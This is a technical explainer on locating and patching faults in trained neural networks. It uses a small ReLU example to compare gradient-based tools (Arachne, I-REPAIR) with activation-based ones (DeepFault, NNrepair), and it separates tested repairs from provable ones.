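# Locating and patching faults in neural networks, and why a tested repair does not prove the property

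## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair is the correction of a trained network that gives wrong outputs on some of its inputs. The repair, or patch, usually keeps the network's structure and changes a small share of its weights, the numbers set during training. The research comes partly from software engineering, which has long had tools that find and fix bugs in ordinary programs, and partly from formal verification, the field concerned with proving systems correct. Some methods accept a patch because it does well on test inputs (heuristic repair), while others require a proof (provable repair).

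### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A ReLU neuron is on for a given input if its sum is positive, and off otherwise.

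The following network has one input x between 0 and 3, three ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 2)

The neurons h1, h2 and h3 each have an input weight of 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2. The output is the sum of their activations, weighted by −2, 4 and −4, plus a bias of 1.

| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
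| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The activation pattern for an input is the record of which neurons are on and which are off. Between 0 and 1 only h1 is on, between 1 and 2 both h1 and h2 are on, and above 2 all three are on. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so f is a straight line on each stretch: 1 − 2x on the first, 2x − 3 on the second, and 5 − 2x on the third. A set of inputs that share one activation pattern is called a linear region, and on each region a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are intervals when the network has one input variable and flat-sided bodies (polytopes) when it has more.

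Training uses gradients to set the weights. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Derivatives of an output can be calculated the same way. At x = 3 the activations are 3, 2 and 1, so these are also the derivatives of f(3) with respect to the three output weights. Raising the weight −2 by 0.1 increases f(3) from −1 to −0.7, while raising the weight −4 on h3 by the same amount increases it only to −0.9.

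### Properties, points and regions

Nobody can repair a network without first stating what correct behaviour would be. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, use a form that is common in the field. A property consists of an input set X and an output set Y, and the network f satisfies it if

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

In their work, X is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is the set of outputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

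Suppose the small network should satisfy the property f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 3. It violates this property on two intervals, 0.5 < x < 1.5 and 2.5 < x ≤ 3. On the first linear region, f(x) = 1 − 2x, which is negative once x passes 0.5. On the second, f(x) = 2x − 3, which is negative until x reaches 1.5. On the third, f(x) = 5 − 2x, which is negative once x passes 2.5. Any x in either interval is a counterexample.

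A repair is called a point repair if X is a finite list of inputs, and a region repair if X is infinite. Requiring f(1) ≥ 0 and f(3) ≥ 0 of the small network is a point repair with two inputs, while requiring f(x) ≥ 0 on the whole interval is a region repair.

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a typical point repair in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They took SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 parameters, and kept only its outputs for nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that modern networks commonly get wrong. The network classified one picture from that collection, of a fox squirrel, as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The property is a list of the 752 photographs, each with the requirement that its true class score highest. The list includes the photographs that the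 network already classified correctly, so a patch must keep those right as well.

The usual test case for region repair is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was developed around a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, can replace the table. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading, and the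 speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 8 applies to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Its input set is a box of sensor readings:

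| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 0 | 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians, counter-clockwise) | −π | −0.75π |
| Intruder's heading relative to own (radians) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 600 | 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 600 | 1,200 |

The intruder is thus behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading. For every reading in the box, either clear of conflict or weak left must have the lowest score. The network breaks this rule. Reluplex, the program the paper is named after, is a verifier, which tries to prove that a network has a property or to find a counterexample. It took about eleven hours to find a counterexample here. Verifiers have since become much faster, and the fastest entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) settled many of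 the ACAS Xu instances in a second or two. The benchmark is still used for both repair and verification.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two ways of checking a collision avoidance network against the table it compresses. Earlier work divided the input space into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid, and used a verifier to check each box. The newer work instead runs the network on every grid point, which is a long but finite list. Only the first method covers the readings between grid points, which an aircraft produces constantly in flight.

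### "Fault" as a working term

In an ordinary program, someone who reads the specification can point to the faulty line, such as one that tests for "greater than" where it should test for "at least". *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) notes that engineers write code from specifications, whereas a network comes out of training on data. The network's code may multiply and add correctly, in which case the fault is in the numbers learned during training and there is no faulty line to find. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that network repair works at a numerical level and lacks the readability of symbolic logic.

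The same problem arises in the small network. The value f(1) = −1 is the sum of the output bias 1 and the product −2·1, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that either number is wrong. A weight can be called faulty only in the sense that it contributes to the violation of some property, or that changing it would remove the violation. These two definitions may identify different weights. Fault localisation, which ranks neurons or weights by how responsible they seem, has to use a definition of this kind.

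The property itself can also be wrong. Property 2 of ACAS Xu concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which would make it the worst choice. Katz and colleagues checked 36 networks and found counterexamples in 35. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the rule did not need to be enforced. Ma and colleagues later stated property 2 as the much stricter requirement that clear of conflict have the *lowest* score, so success rates on "property 2" in different papers may refer to different rules.

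Faults in this sense include wrong classifications, unequal treatment of demographic groups, sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, broken safety rules, and backdoors. To create a backdoor, an attacker plants a hidden trigger in part of the training data and gives those examples a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network then outputs that label whenever the trigger is present but behaves normally on clean inputs. In one of the attacks that Ma and colleagues reproduced, the trigger is a white square of five by five pixels in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images. A network trained on these images to read house numbers classified 95.9% of clean images correctly but only 8.4% of images with the square, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. For the repair, they assumed a defender who has caught 50 triggered images, and required the network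 to output the true class for each of them. This is a point repair because it covers only those 50 images, although the defender cares about every image on which someone might put the square.

A wrong loss function, a badly chosen learning rate or a missing layer is a fault in the training program. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compare a separate family of tools that look for such faults. These tools identify the setting that a developer should change before training again, while localisation in the sense above ranks the weights or neurons of an already trained network.

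### What a repair should achieve

Sotoudeh and Thakur list four requirements for a repair. The repaired network should be correct on the inputs that prompted the repair (efficacy) and on similar inputs (generalisation), and it should behave as before on dissimilar inputs (locality). The repair procedure should not need too much computation (efficiency). One can measure generalisation as the share of similar faulty inputs, held back from the repair, that the patch corrects.

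The first three conflict, and the results on the 752 photographs show how strongly. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on a small set of new examples. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet until it classified all 752 correctly, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 13 to 15 percentage points, depending on the settings. They also tried a gentler version that changed a single layer, penalised large changes and stopped early. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but the network still misclassified about four fifths of the photographs.

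Sun and colleagues measure locality by accuracy. In their statement of the problem, the rate of violations must fall to some threshold, and accuracy on clean data may drop by no more than a set tolerance. But a patch that corrects fifty images and spoils fifty others leaves accuracy unchanged. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore also counts the inputs that the old network had right and the new one gets wrong. It gives the example of a doctor who has learned where a diagnostic model can be trusted. An update that is better on average but fails in places the doctor doesn't expect may lead to a wrong diagnosis.

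A network can't always be retrained with the faulty inputs added, because the original data may be unavailable. They may be private medical records, or a regulation may have required the company to delete them. Retraining is also slow and expensive for large networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur add that it can change the network arbitrarily and so introduce new errors. Sohn and colleagues point out that retraining aims at overall accuracy, which can rise while a particular mistake survives, even a dangerous one such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour. A patch can target that mistake directly.

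These are good reasons to patch a network in the situations they describe, but they do not make patching the better method in general, and Sohn and colleagues present theirs as a complement to training. In a comparison of 16 methods under the same set-up by You and colleagues, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected more errors and raised accuracy more than methods that adjust selected neurons. No method achieved the best correction while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, robustness and previously correct answers. However, the faults in this study were wrong predictions in general, where more and better data can be expected to help. The study excluded backdoors and did not test whether any method could enforce a rule like property 8 on a whole box of inputs.

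## The case for targeted patches, and finding weights by their gradients

Patching can help someone who has just found a serious mistake in a trained network they already use. Retraining is slow and can introduce new errors. It may also require more labelled examples, and preparing those is often the most expensive part of machine learning. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) add in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining involves chance, so nobody can know beforehand whether it will remove the mistake. A patch to a dozen weights can be ready in minutes and used until there is time to retrain properly.

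Some mistakes are also much worse than others. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* was written with input from car companies, which supplied risk levels for different misclassifications. Errors involving pedestrians call for particular care. The user of a patch may accept a few more harmless errors to remove a dangerous one.

Supporters of targeted patches assume that changing few weights leaves most of the network's behavior unchanged, which isn't true in general. In the small network, changing only the output weight on h1 changes f(x) for every x above 0. The effect of a patch depends on which weights it changes and by how much, so supporters need a good way to choose the weights.

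### What a gradient measures

Suppose the only known failure of the small network is f(3) = −1, where the property requires at least 0. A suitable loss is the amount by which the output falls short:

L = max(0, −f(3))

The loss is now 1, and it falls as f(3) rises. Its derivatives with respect to the output weights on h1, h2 and h3 are therefore −3, −2 and −1, which are the derivatives of f(3) with the sign reversed, so raising any of the three weights lowers the loss.

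A small change to a weight with a large gradient has a large effect on the error. Raising the weight on h1 by 1/3, from −2 to −5/3, brings f(3) up to exactly 0. The weight on h2 would have to rise by 1/2 to have the same effect, and the weight on h3 by 1. Gradients also take little compute, because one backward pass yields the derivatives for all weights at once, even if there are millions.

However, a large gradient doesn't show that training gave the weight a wrong value. The weight on h1 ranks first only because h1 has the largest activation at x = 3. The gradient on a failing input also doesn't show how changing the weight would affect the network's output on other inputs.

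### Arachne's first version

Arachne is the best-known repair tool that selects weights by gradient. Its 2019 version considers only the weights leading into the final layer. It sorts them by the size of their gradient on the failing inputs and keeps the top of the list, twenty weights for each failing input. It also calculates the forward impact of each weight it keeps, defined as the weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from. Forward impact measures how much the weight currently contributes to the output, while the gradient measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed.

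Arachne doesn't add the two scores together. It takes the Pareto front, which consists of every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. For the small network at x = 3, ignoring signs, the scores are:

| Output weight | Gradient | Forward impact | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (on h1) | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | yes |
| 4 (on h2) | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | yes |
| −4 (on h3) | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | no |

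The weight on h1 has the largest gradient and the weight on h2 has the largest forward impact, so neither is higher on both scores. Each is higher than the weight on h3 on both scores. Arachne would therefore look for new values for the weights on h1 and h2 and leave the weight on h3 unchanged.

The search for new values uses particle swarm optimisation. Arachne creates 100 candidate patches, each a list of new values for the selected weights, drawn at random from a distribution that resembles the existing weights of the layer. In every round each candidate moves towards a mixture of the best position it has had so far and the best that any candidate has had. A fitness function decides what counts as best:

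fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss(failing) + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss(passing) + 1)

N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of inputs that stay correct out of 200 sampled passing inputs. The losses let the search detect progress on an image before its classification changes.

Sohn and colleagues tried this on image classifiers that they had deliberately undertrained so that there would be many errors. One classifier, for a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes called CIFAR-10, most often erred by classifying cats as dogs. A patch based on five such images removed 27.5% of these errors on the training data and 21.3% on the test data. It also made the network classify more dogs as cats.

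For comparison, they then retrained the networks on the same images. On CIFAR-10's second most frequent error, birds classified as deer, retraining corrected 75% of the target images and Arachne only 44%. But they counted a run as successful only if it corrected at least one target and broke none of the 200 passing images. Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and retraining in 20%, although retraining broke only about 1% of the passing images and raised overall accuracy. Which method did better on this error depends on how much one broken image matters. For another error, on a network that classifies German traffic signs, Arachne did better on both measures, correcting 52% of the targets against 10% for retraining.

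### The revised version

*NeuRecover* (2022) points out that Arachne chose its weights by looking only at misclassified inputs. It could therefore select weights that correct answers also depended on, and changing them would break those answers. *NeuRecover* uses the training history to find saved earlier versions of the network that classified a failing input correctly, and it avoids weights that matter for inputs the network now gets right.

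The revised Arachne that Sohn and colleagues later published brings the passing inputs into the scoring. It draws a random sample of passing inputs, as many as there are failing ones, and calculates both scores on each group. The final score is a ratio:

score = score on failing inputs / (1 + score on passing inputs)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also weakens the correction where scores are small. If a weight scores 0.01 on the passing inputs, dividing by 1.01 changes almost nothing.

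In the small network, we can use x = 2, where f(2) = 1, as the passing input and keep the simple forward impact of the first version. The impacts at x = 2 are 4, 4 and 0, the last because h3 is off there. The ratios are 6/5 = 1.2, 8/5 = 1.6 and 4/1 = 4. The gradient scores remain 3, 2 and 1, because the loss at x = 2 is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights. The weight on h3 now has the highest forward impact and joins the Pareto front. It is a good candidate because raising it from −4 to −3 brings f(3) to 0 and leaves f(x) unchanged for every x up to 2.

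The revised version covers all layers, so it needs a more general definition of forward impact. For a weight that leads from neuron i to neuron j, forward impact is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j, where each input is a weight times an activation, multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to neuron j. A weight scores highly only if it supplies a large share of its neuron's input and that neuron strongly affects the output. The Pareto front is usually short, averaging between 8 and 14 weights in three test networks.

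Differential evolution replaces the particle swarm. It also keeps 100 candidate patches, but improves them by recombination. For each candidate, the program picks three others at random, A, B and C, and forms a trial patch

A + F · (B − C)

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. Most of the trial's values come from this formula, and the rest come from the old candidate. The trial replaces the old candidate if its fitness is at least as high. The search ends after 100 generations, or sooner if the best candidate hasn't changed for ten. It uses no gradients, so in Arachne gradients help decide where to make a change but not what the change should be.

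The new fitness function gives each input a score of 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(loss + 1) if not. It then adds the scores of the inputs that passed before the patch to α times the scores of those that failed. Making the network more confident about an input it already classifies correctly doesn't raise the fitness. The number α, which is 10 by default, sets how much repairs count relative to damage. Suppose a misclassified input has a loss of 1 and so scores 0.5. Correcting one failing input then adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the fitness, while breaking one passing input subtracts 0.5, so the search will accept a patch that breaks nine such inputs to repair one.

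### What Arachne repairs and what it breaks

Sohn and colleagues tested the revised version of Arachne on five image classifiers, targeting the three most frequent types of error in each. They used half of the test images for the repair and the other half to test whether it generalised. On average, the patches corrected 61.3% of the unseen errors of the targeted type, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, an older tool. Apricot trains many smaller models on parts of the training data, moves the network's weights towards those of the models that classify a failing input correctly, and continues training. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes per repair, while Apricot took from 1.5 to nearly 10 hours.

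The setup of this comparison favours Arachne. Apricot aims at overall accuracy, and to make the experiment feasible, Sohn and colleagues cut its extra training from twenty passes through the data to five and stopped it early. Apricot changed nothing on two of the networks. You and colleagues later ran both tools on a small network for handwritten digits, this time to correct errors of every kind. Apricot corrected more than 70% of the errors in almost fourteen hours, while Arachne corrected about 13% in just over a minute.

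Arachne does best when the failing inputs have something in common. A patch for cats classified as dogs corrected 83% of the images used in the repair and 71% of the unseen ones. When Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of all misclassified images, it corrected only 9% to 13% of them, depending on the dataset. It also did poorly with few examples. After a patch based on about a dozen examples of one confusion between traffic signs, the network made that error more often than before.

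The fifteen repairs seem to have had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on test images and rose slightly in two cases. Accuracy on single classes sometimes changed much more. With α at 10, a patch against classifying cats as dogs raised accuracy on cats by 40 points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. With α at 1, the changes were about 6 and 4 points. The patch mostly made the network more likely to answer "cat", not much better at telling cats from dogs. That may be what the user wants if one mistake is dangerous and the opposite one harmless, as with a missed stop sign, but not if both matter.

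A repair of a biased classifier involved the same trade-off. The network classified photographs of faces by gender, and only 22% of the faces in its data were female. It misclassified 13.2% of the women in the test set and a far smaller share of the men. Arachne reduced the error for women to 11.5%, but the error for men at least doubled, to 5.6%. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, the patch caused about six new errors on men for each error it removed on women. Sohn and colleagues argue that a quick rebalancing may be necessary in such cases even though it reduces accuracy.

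Forward impact seems to limit the damage. When they selected weights by gradient alone, the CIFAR-10 patches corrected 13.6% of the random errors instead of 10.8%, but broke 5.9% of the correct images instead of 3.1%. They suspect that a weight with a large gradient but little current influence has to change a lot before the classification changes, and that these large changes also affect other inputs.

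### Using gradients for the change as well

In *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) present I-REPAIR, a tool for repairing a network when the original training data are gone. The user has a list of misclassified inputs and some correctly classified ones. I-REPAIR compares the gradients on the two groups, selects weights that influence the failing inputs more than the correct ones, and fine-tunes only those weights by ordinary gradient descent. Henriksen and colleagues report that this reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other repair methods.

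Sohn and colleagues had tried something similar as a baseline. They took the weights that Arachne had selected and retrained only those, and almost nothing changed. Their explanation was that gradient descent gets stuck where the loss is uneven, while differential evolution can jump across. This can't be the whole story, because I-REPAIR made large changes with gradient descent in the comparison by You and colleagues. The result for CIFAR-10 is instructive. The network there misclassified about 690 of 5,000 test images:

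| Tool | Errors corrected | Correct images broken |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | about 37 | about 37 |
| I-REPAIR | about 135 | about 370 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which are averages over three runs. I-REPAIR corrected more than three times as many errors but did ten times as much damage. It also severely reduced accuracy on three of the other four datasets, and You and colleagues blame overfitting to the failing inputs. These losses are hard to reconcile with the small ones that Henriksen and colleagues report. The size of the task may explain part of the difference, since I-REPAIR was meant for a limited list of mistakes and the CIFAR-10 network probably had several hundred.

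In the table, Arachne introduced as many misclassifications as it corrected. On a much larger network for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, Arachne corrected 0.34% of the errors after more than seven hours.

### Recent descendants

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne's approach to reduce unequal treatment of groups. They argue that retraining may not reach the weights behind a bias unless the training objective includes fairness. Their tool looks for the weights that contribute most to differences between groups, such as men and women, and searches for new values that reduce those differences. They tested it on four collections of face images and four tables of personal records, including data on criminal defendants and on income. It improved fairness more consistently than Arachne while preserving accuracy. Removing the fairness criterion from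 either the selection of weights or the search for new values made the results worse, so it isn't enough to search for a fair patch among weights chosen for ordinary errors.

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts Arachne's method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It was tested on an image classifier whose twelve blocks each contain a layer of 3,072 hidden neurons. Arachne's original scoring, applied to the weights around these neurons, corrected on average 17.1% of unseen errors of the targeted type. RepTran multiplies Arachne's two scores by a third, which depends on how strongly and how variably each neuron responds to misclassified images, and it corrected 74.7%. It also took about eight minutes per repair instead of ten.

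Part of the improvement could come from changing more weights, since RepTran lets the user choose how many to change, while Arachne's Pareto front determines the number. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore set the number for Arachne too, and RepTran still repaired more at every number they tried. The test sets are small, however, with 8 to 42 misclassified images for each type of error.

### Where gradients mislead

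A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a patch may need a large one. This makes no difference for the small network's output weights, because f(3) changes linearly with each of them. It does matter for the input weight of h3, which is 1. The derivative of f(3) with respect to this weight is −4 · 3 = −12, larger in magnitude than for any output weight. Lowering the weight by 1 raises f(3) by only 4, rather than the 12 calculated from the derivative, because h3 switches off after the first third of the change and has no further effect.

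The opposite error, a zero gradient on a useful weight, is harder to notice. Take x = 0.9 as the failing input, where f(0.9) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The sum inside h2 is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so h2 is off. A small change to its input weight leaves it off, so the gradient is zero. But raising that weight from 1 to 4/3 makes the sum 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. h2 then adds 4 · 0.2 = 0.8 to the output, which brings f(0.9) to 0. The same change makes the output positive for every x from just above 0.9 up to 3, so only inputs between 0.5 and 0.9 still violate the property. No other change to a single weight in this section repairs as much, yet this weight would come last in a ranking by gradients at x = 0.9.

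The ranking also depends on which failures the user has found. At x = 3, the neuron h2 is on, and the derivative for the same input weight is 4 · 3 = 12.

The revised forward impact can partly correct this because it uses the derivative with respect to h2's output, which is 4, and so bypasses h2's own ReLU. The input weight then scores 4 instead of 0 at x = 0.9 and can still reach the Pareto front. This doesn't always help in a deeper network, because neurons that are off in later layers can also block the derivative.

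Results from verification show how much this can matter in larger networks. Many verifiers split a hard problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off, and choosing the right neuron saves a lot of work. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compared two ways of estimating each neuron's influence. One used the ordinary gradient at a single input. The other used a linear relaxation, which bounds the network between linear functions over a whole set of inputs and so still captures the influence of a neuron that is off at one of them. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, the verifier needed 8 cases on average with the relaxation and more than 300,000 with the gradient. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients that vanish or become noisy as they pass through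 many layers. Choosing a neuron to split is a different task from choosing a weight to repair, but both rely on a ranking by influence.

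## Finding neurons by their activations

A standard way to find faults in an ordinary program is to run it on many tests and record which statements each test executes. An engineer should first inspect the statements that run in most failing tests and few passing ones. This method is called spectrum-based fault localisation. Its best-known formula, Tarantula, did better than four other techniques in an early comparison by Jones and Harrold. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) still uses Tarantula. It divides a robot's workspace into small cubes and applies the formula to find the cubes that the robot's arm tends to enter when it fails.

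A network computes all its neurons on every input, so whether a neuron was executed can't distinguish it from the others. Researchers usually record which neurons were active instead, meaning that their activation exceeded some threshold, normally zero for ReLU neurons. Unlike gradient scores, this only requires running the network, without computing derivatives.

In the small network, the input 1.8 passes, since f(1.8) = 0.6, and its activation pattern is on, on, off. The input 3 fails with the pattern on, on, on. Only the third neuron, h3, differs, so this comparison points to h3 as the neuron to repair. The gradient at x = 3 ranked the output weight on h1 first, but h3 is the better choice here, because raising its output weight to −3 removes the whole violation between 2.5 and 3 and leaves f(x) unchanged for x up to 2.

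### Four counts and two formulas

With more than two inputs, some counting is needed. For each neuron, the method keeps four numbers:

| | Failing inputs | Passing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | a_f | a_p |
| Neuron inactive | n_f | n_p |

Two common formulas turn these into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_p / (a_p + n_p)]

Ochiai = a_f / √((a_f + n_f) · (a_f + a_p))

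Tarantula compares the share of failing inputs that activate a neuron with the share of passing inputs that do. The score is 0.5 if the shares are equal and 1 if only failing inputs activate the neuron. Ochiai is high only if most failing inputs activate the neuron and most inputs that activate it fail. With 1.8 and 3 as the test inputs, h3 scores 1 on both formulas, while h1 and h2 score 0.5 on Tarantula and 0.71 on Ochiai.

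The formulas can disagree. Suppose a network fails on 10 inputs and passes on 90:

| Neuron | Active in failures | Active in passes | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Tarantula ranks B first, although B was inactive in eight of the ten failures. Ochiai ranks A first.

### DeepFault

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first paper to apply these formulas to neurons. It counted activations in the hidden layers separately for each class, because images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons, and selected the neurons with the highest scores.

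DeepFault uses these neurons to generate new failing inputs and does not repair them. It starts from a correctly classified image and changes each pixel by at most a tenth of its range, in the direction that raises the suspicious neurons' activations. Eniser and colleagues measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly, and compared this with the result of raising the activations of randomly chosen neurons.

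The DeepFault experiments used six small image classifiers, three for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10. On one of the digit networks, accuracy fell to 20% when DeepFault targeted the ten neurons with the highest Ochiai scores, and to 75% when it targeted ten random ones. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only to 88% with Ochiai, compared with 91% with random selection and just over 60% with Tarantula. A third formula, D*, was no better than random selection on the CIFAR-10 networks.

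The experiment shows that the suspicious neurons strongly influence the output, but it does not show that their weights are insufficiently trained, as Eniser and colleagues conclude. A well-trained neuron that detects the top stroke of a 7 would also cause an error if someone forced it on for a picture of a 1. Testing their conclusion would require changing the weights of the suspicious neurons and checking whether the original failures disappear.

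### How NNrepair turns activations into a patch

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) repairs a network by changing the weights of a single layer, either the last hidden layer or the output layer. To repair the hidden layer, it starts from activation patterns.

For each class, NNrepair looks for a pattern that correctly classified images share. It records which neurons are on and off for thousands of training images and learns a decision tree from these records. Each pattern is a rule such as "if neurons 4 and 19 are on and neuron 7 is off, the image is a 3". A pattern usually includes only some of the neurons in the layer. If a class has several patterns, NNrepair uses the one that fits the most images. On average, the chosen patterns fitted between 1,000 and 2,500 of the roughly 6,000 training images in a class.

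When the network misclassifies an image of a 3, NNrepair compares the image's activations with the pattern for 3 and marks each neuron that deviates. In the experiments, it marked between one and ten neurons. It can mark a neuron for being off when it should be on, whereas Tarantula and Ochiai give high scores only to neurons that are on during failures.

A marked neuron may have hundreds of incoming weights, so NNrepair ranks them. It multiplies each weight by its incoming activation and takes the absolute value. The weight's score is the average of this value over the failing inputs minus the average over the passing inputs. The weights with the top 10% of scores become candidates for change.

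NNrepair then adds an unknown δ to each of these weights. The activations from the previous layer are known, so the sum inside a marked neuron is a linear expression in the unknowns. For each listed input, failing or passing, the sum must be positive if the pattern has the neuron on, and at most zero if the pattern has it off. A constraint solver searches for small values of δ that meet all these conditions.

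The small network shows how this works, if we take the pattern on, on, off from the passing input 1.8. The failing input 3 deviates at h3, whose only input weight is 1. The conditions are:

3 · (1 + δ) − 2 ≤ 0

1.8 · (1 + δ) − 2 ≤ 0

The first requires δ ≤ −1/3, which also satisfies the second. Setting δ = −1/3 keeps h3 off for every x up to 3 and raises f(3) from −1 to 3.

NNrepair repairs one class at a time to keep the problem small, which produces a set of "experts", each a copy of the network repaired for one class. It can run the experts side by side and choose between their answers, or merge them into one network. Repairing the output layer is simpler because it needs no pattern. The suspect neuron is the output for the correct class, and the conditions require it to exceed every other output on the listed inputs.

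### What NNrepair achieved

Usman and colleagues tried the tool in three scenarios: raising overall accuracy, removing a backdoor, and making the network resist adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause an error. The table gives their best results, in percentage points of accuracy on test images:

| Scenario | Network | Backdoored or adversarial images | Ordinary images |
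|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Digits | – | +0.20 |
| Overall accuracy | CIFAR-10 | – | +0.16 |
| Backdoor | Digits | +45.56 | −3.11 |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| Adversarial images | Digits | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| Adversarial images | CIFAR-10 | +0.34 | −0.07 |

The one large success is the backdoor in the digit network, where repair raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 10.4% to 55.9%. That repair was to the output layer and did not use activation patterns. Repairing the hidden layer with patterns raised accuracy on the same images by only 1.8 points. The 10.4-point gain on adversarial digits also came from repairing the output layer. Patterns did better in some other cases, but the gains there were a fraction of a point. These results are therefore weak evidence that deviating neurons are the right ones to repair.

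NNrepair's gains in overall accuracy are also small, though Usman and colleagues note that they required no new data or retraining. On the weaker of their two digit networks, NNrepair gained 0.20 points, while MODE, an older tool that retrains a network on selected images, gained 0.37. On the better network, NNrepair gained 0.02 points and MODE lost 0.40.

### What the solver guarantees

When NNrepair repairs the output layer, the constraint solver's solution guarantees that the expert classifies every listed input correctly, but guarantees nothing about other inputs. Usman and colleagues listed only five failing and five passing images per class, plus up to 100 ordinary images in the backdoor and adversarial scenarios. With more images or more unknown weights, the solver often found that no solution existed. The repaired digit network still misclassified 44% of other images with the same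 backdoor trigger.

For a hidden layer, the solver guarantees only that the listed inputs match the pattern. NNrepair's rule that images with this pattern belong to the class comes from the training data and may have exceptions. In the small network, the input 1.2 has the same pattern as 1.8, yet f(1.2) = −0.6. Changing activations to match the pattern can't repair this failure, because they already match it. Usman and colleagues give a similar example and use output-layer repair for it.

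Even a listed input can still fail after the repair. At the failing input 0.9, h2 is off but the pattern requires it to be on. Any input weight above 10/9 switches h2 on and satisfies the solver's constraint, but the input still fails unless the weight is at least 4/3.

Merging the experts can break even these limited guarantees. In a hidden layer, NNrepair averages the changes that different experts make to a weight, and the average may not satisfy any expert's conditions. In the output layer, each expert changes different weights, so no averaging is needed. But each expert's guarantee depends on the outputs for the other classes staying the same, and merging changes those outputs.

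NNrepair is thus a point repair at most, since none of its conditions covers a region. The patch δ = −1/3 happens to remove the small network's whole violation between 2.5 and 3, although the solver used only the points 1.8 and 3. It does not change the violation between 0.5 and 1.5, where h3 was already off. Usman and colleagues write that their method "does not provide any formal guarantees" and judge it by its accuracy on test images.

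### From single neurons to paths and blocks

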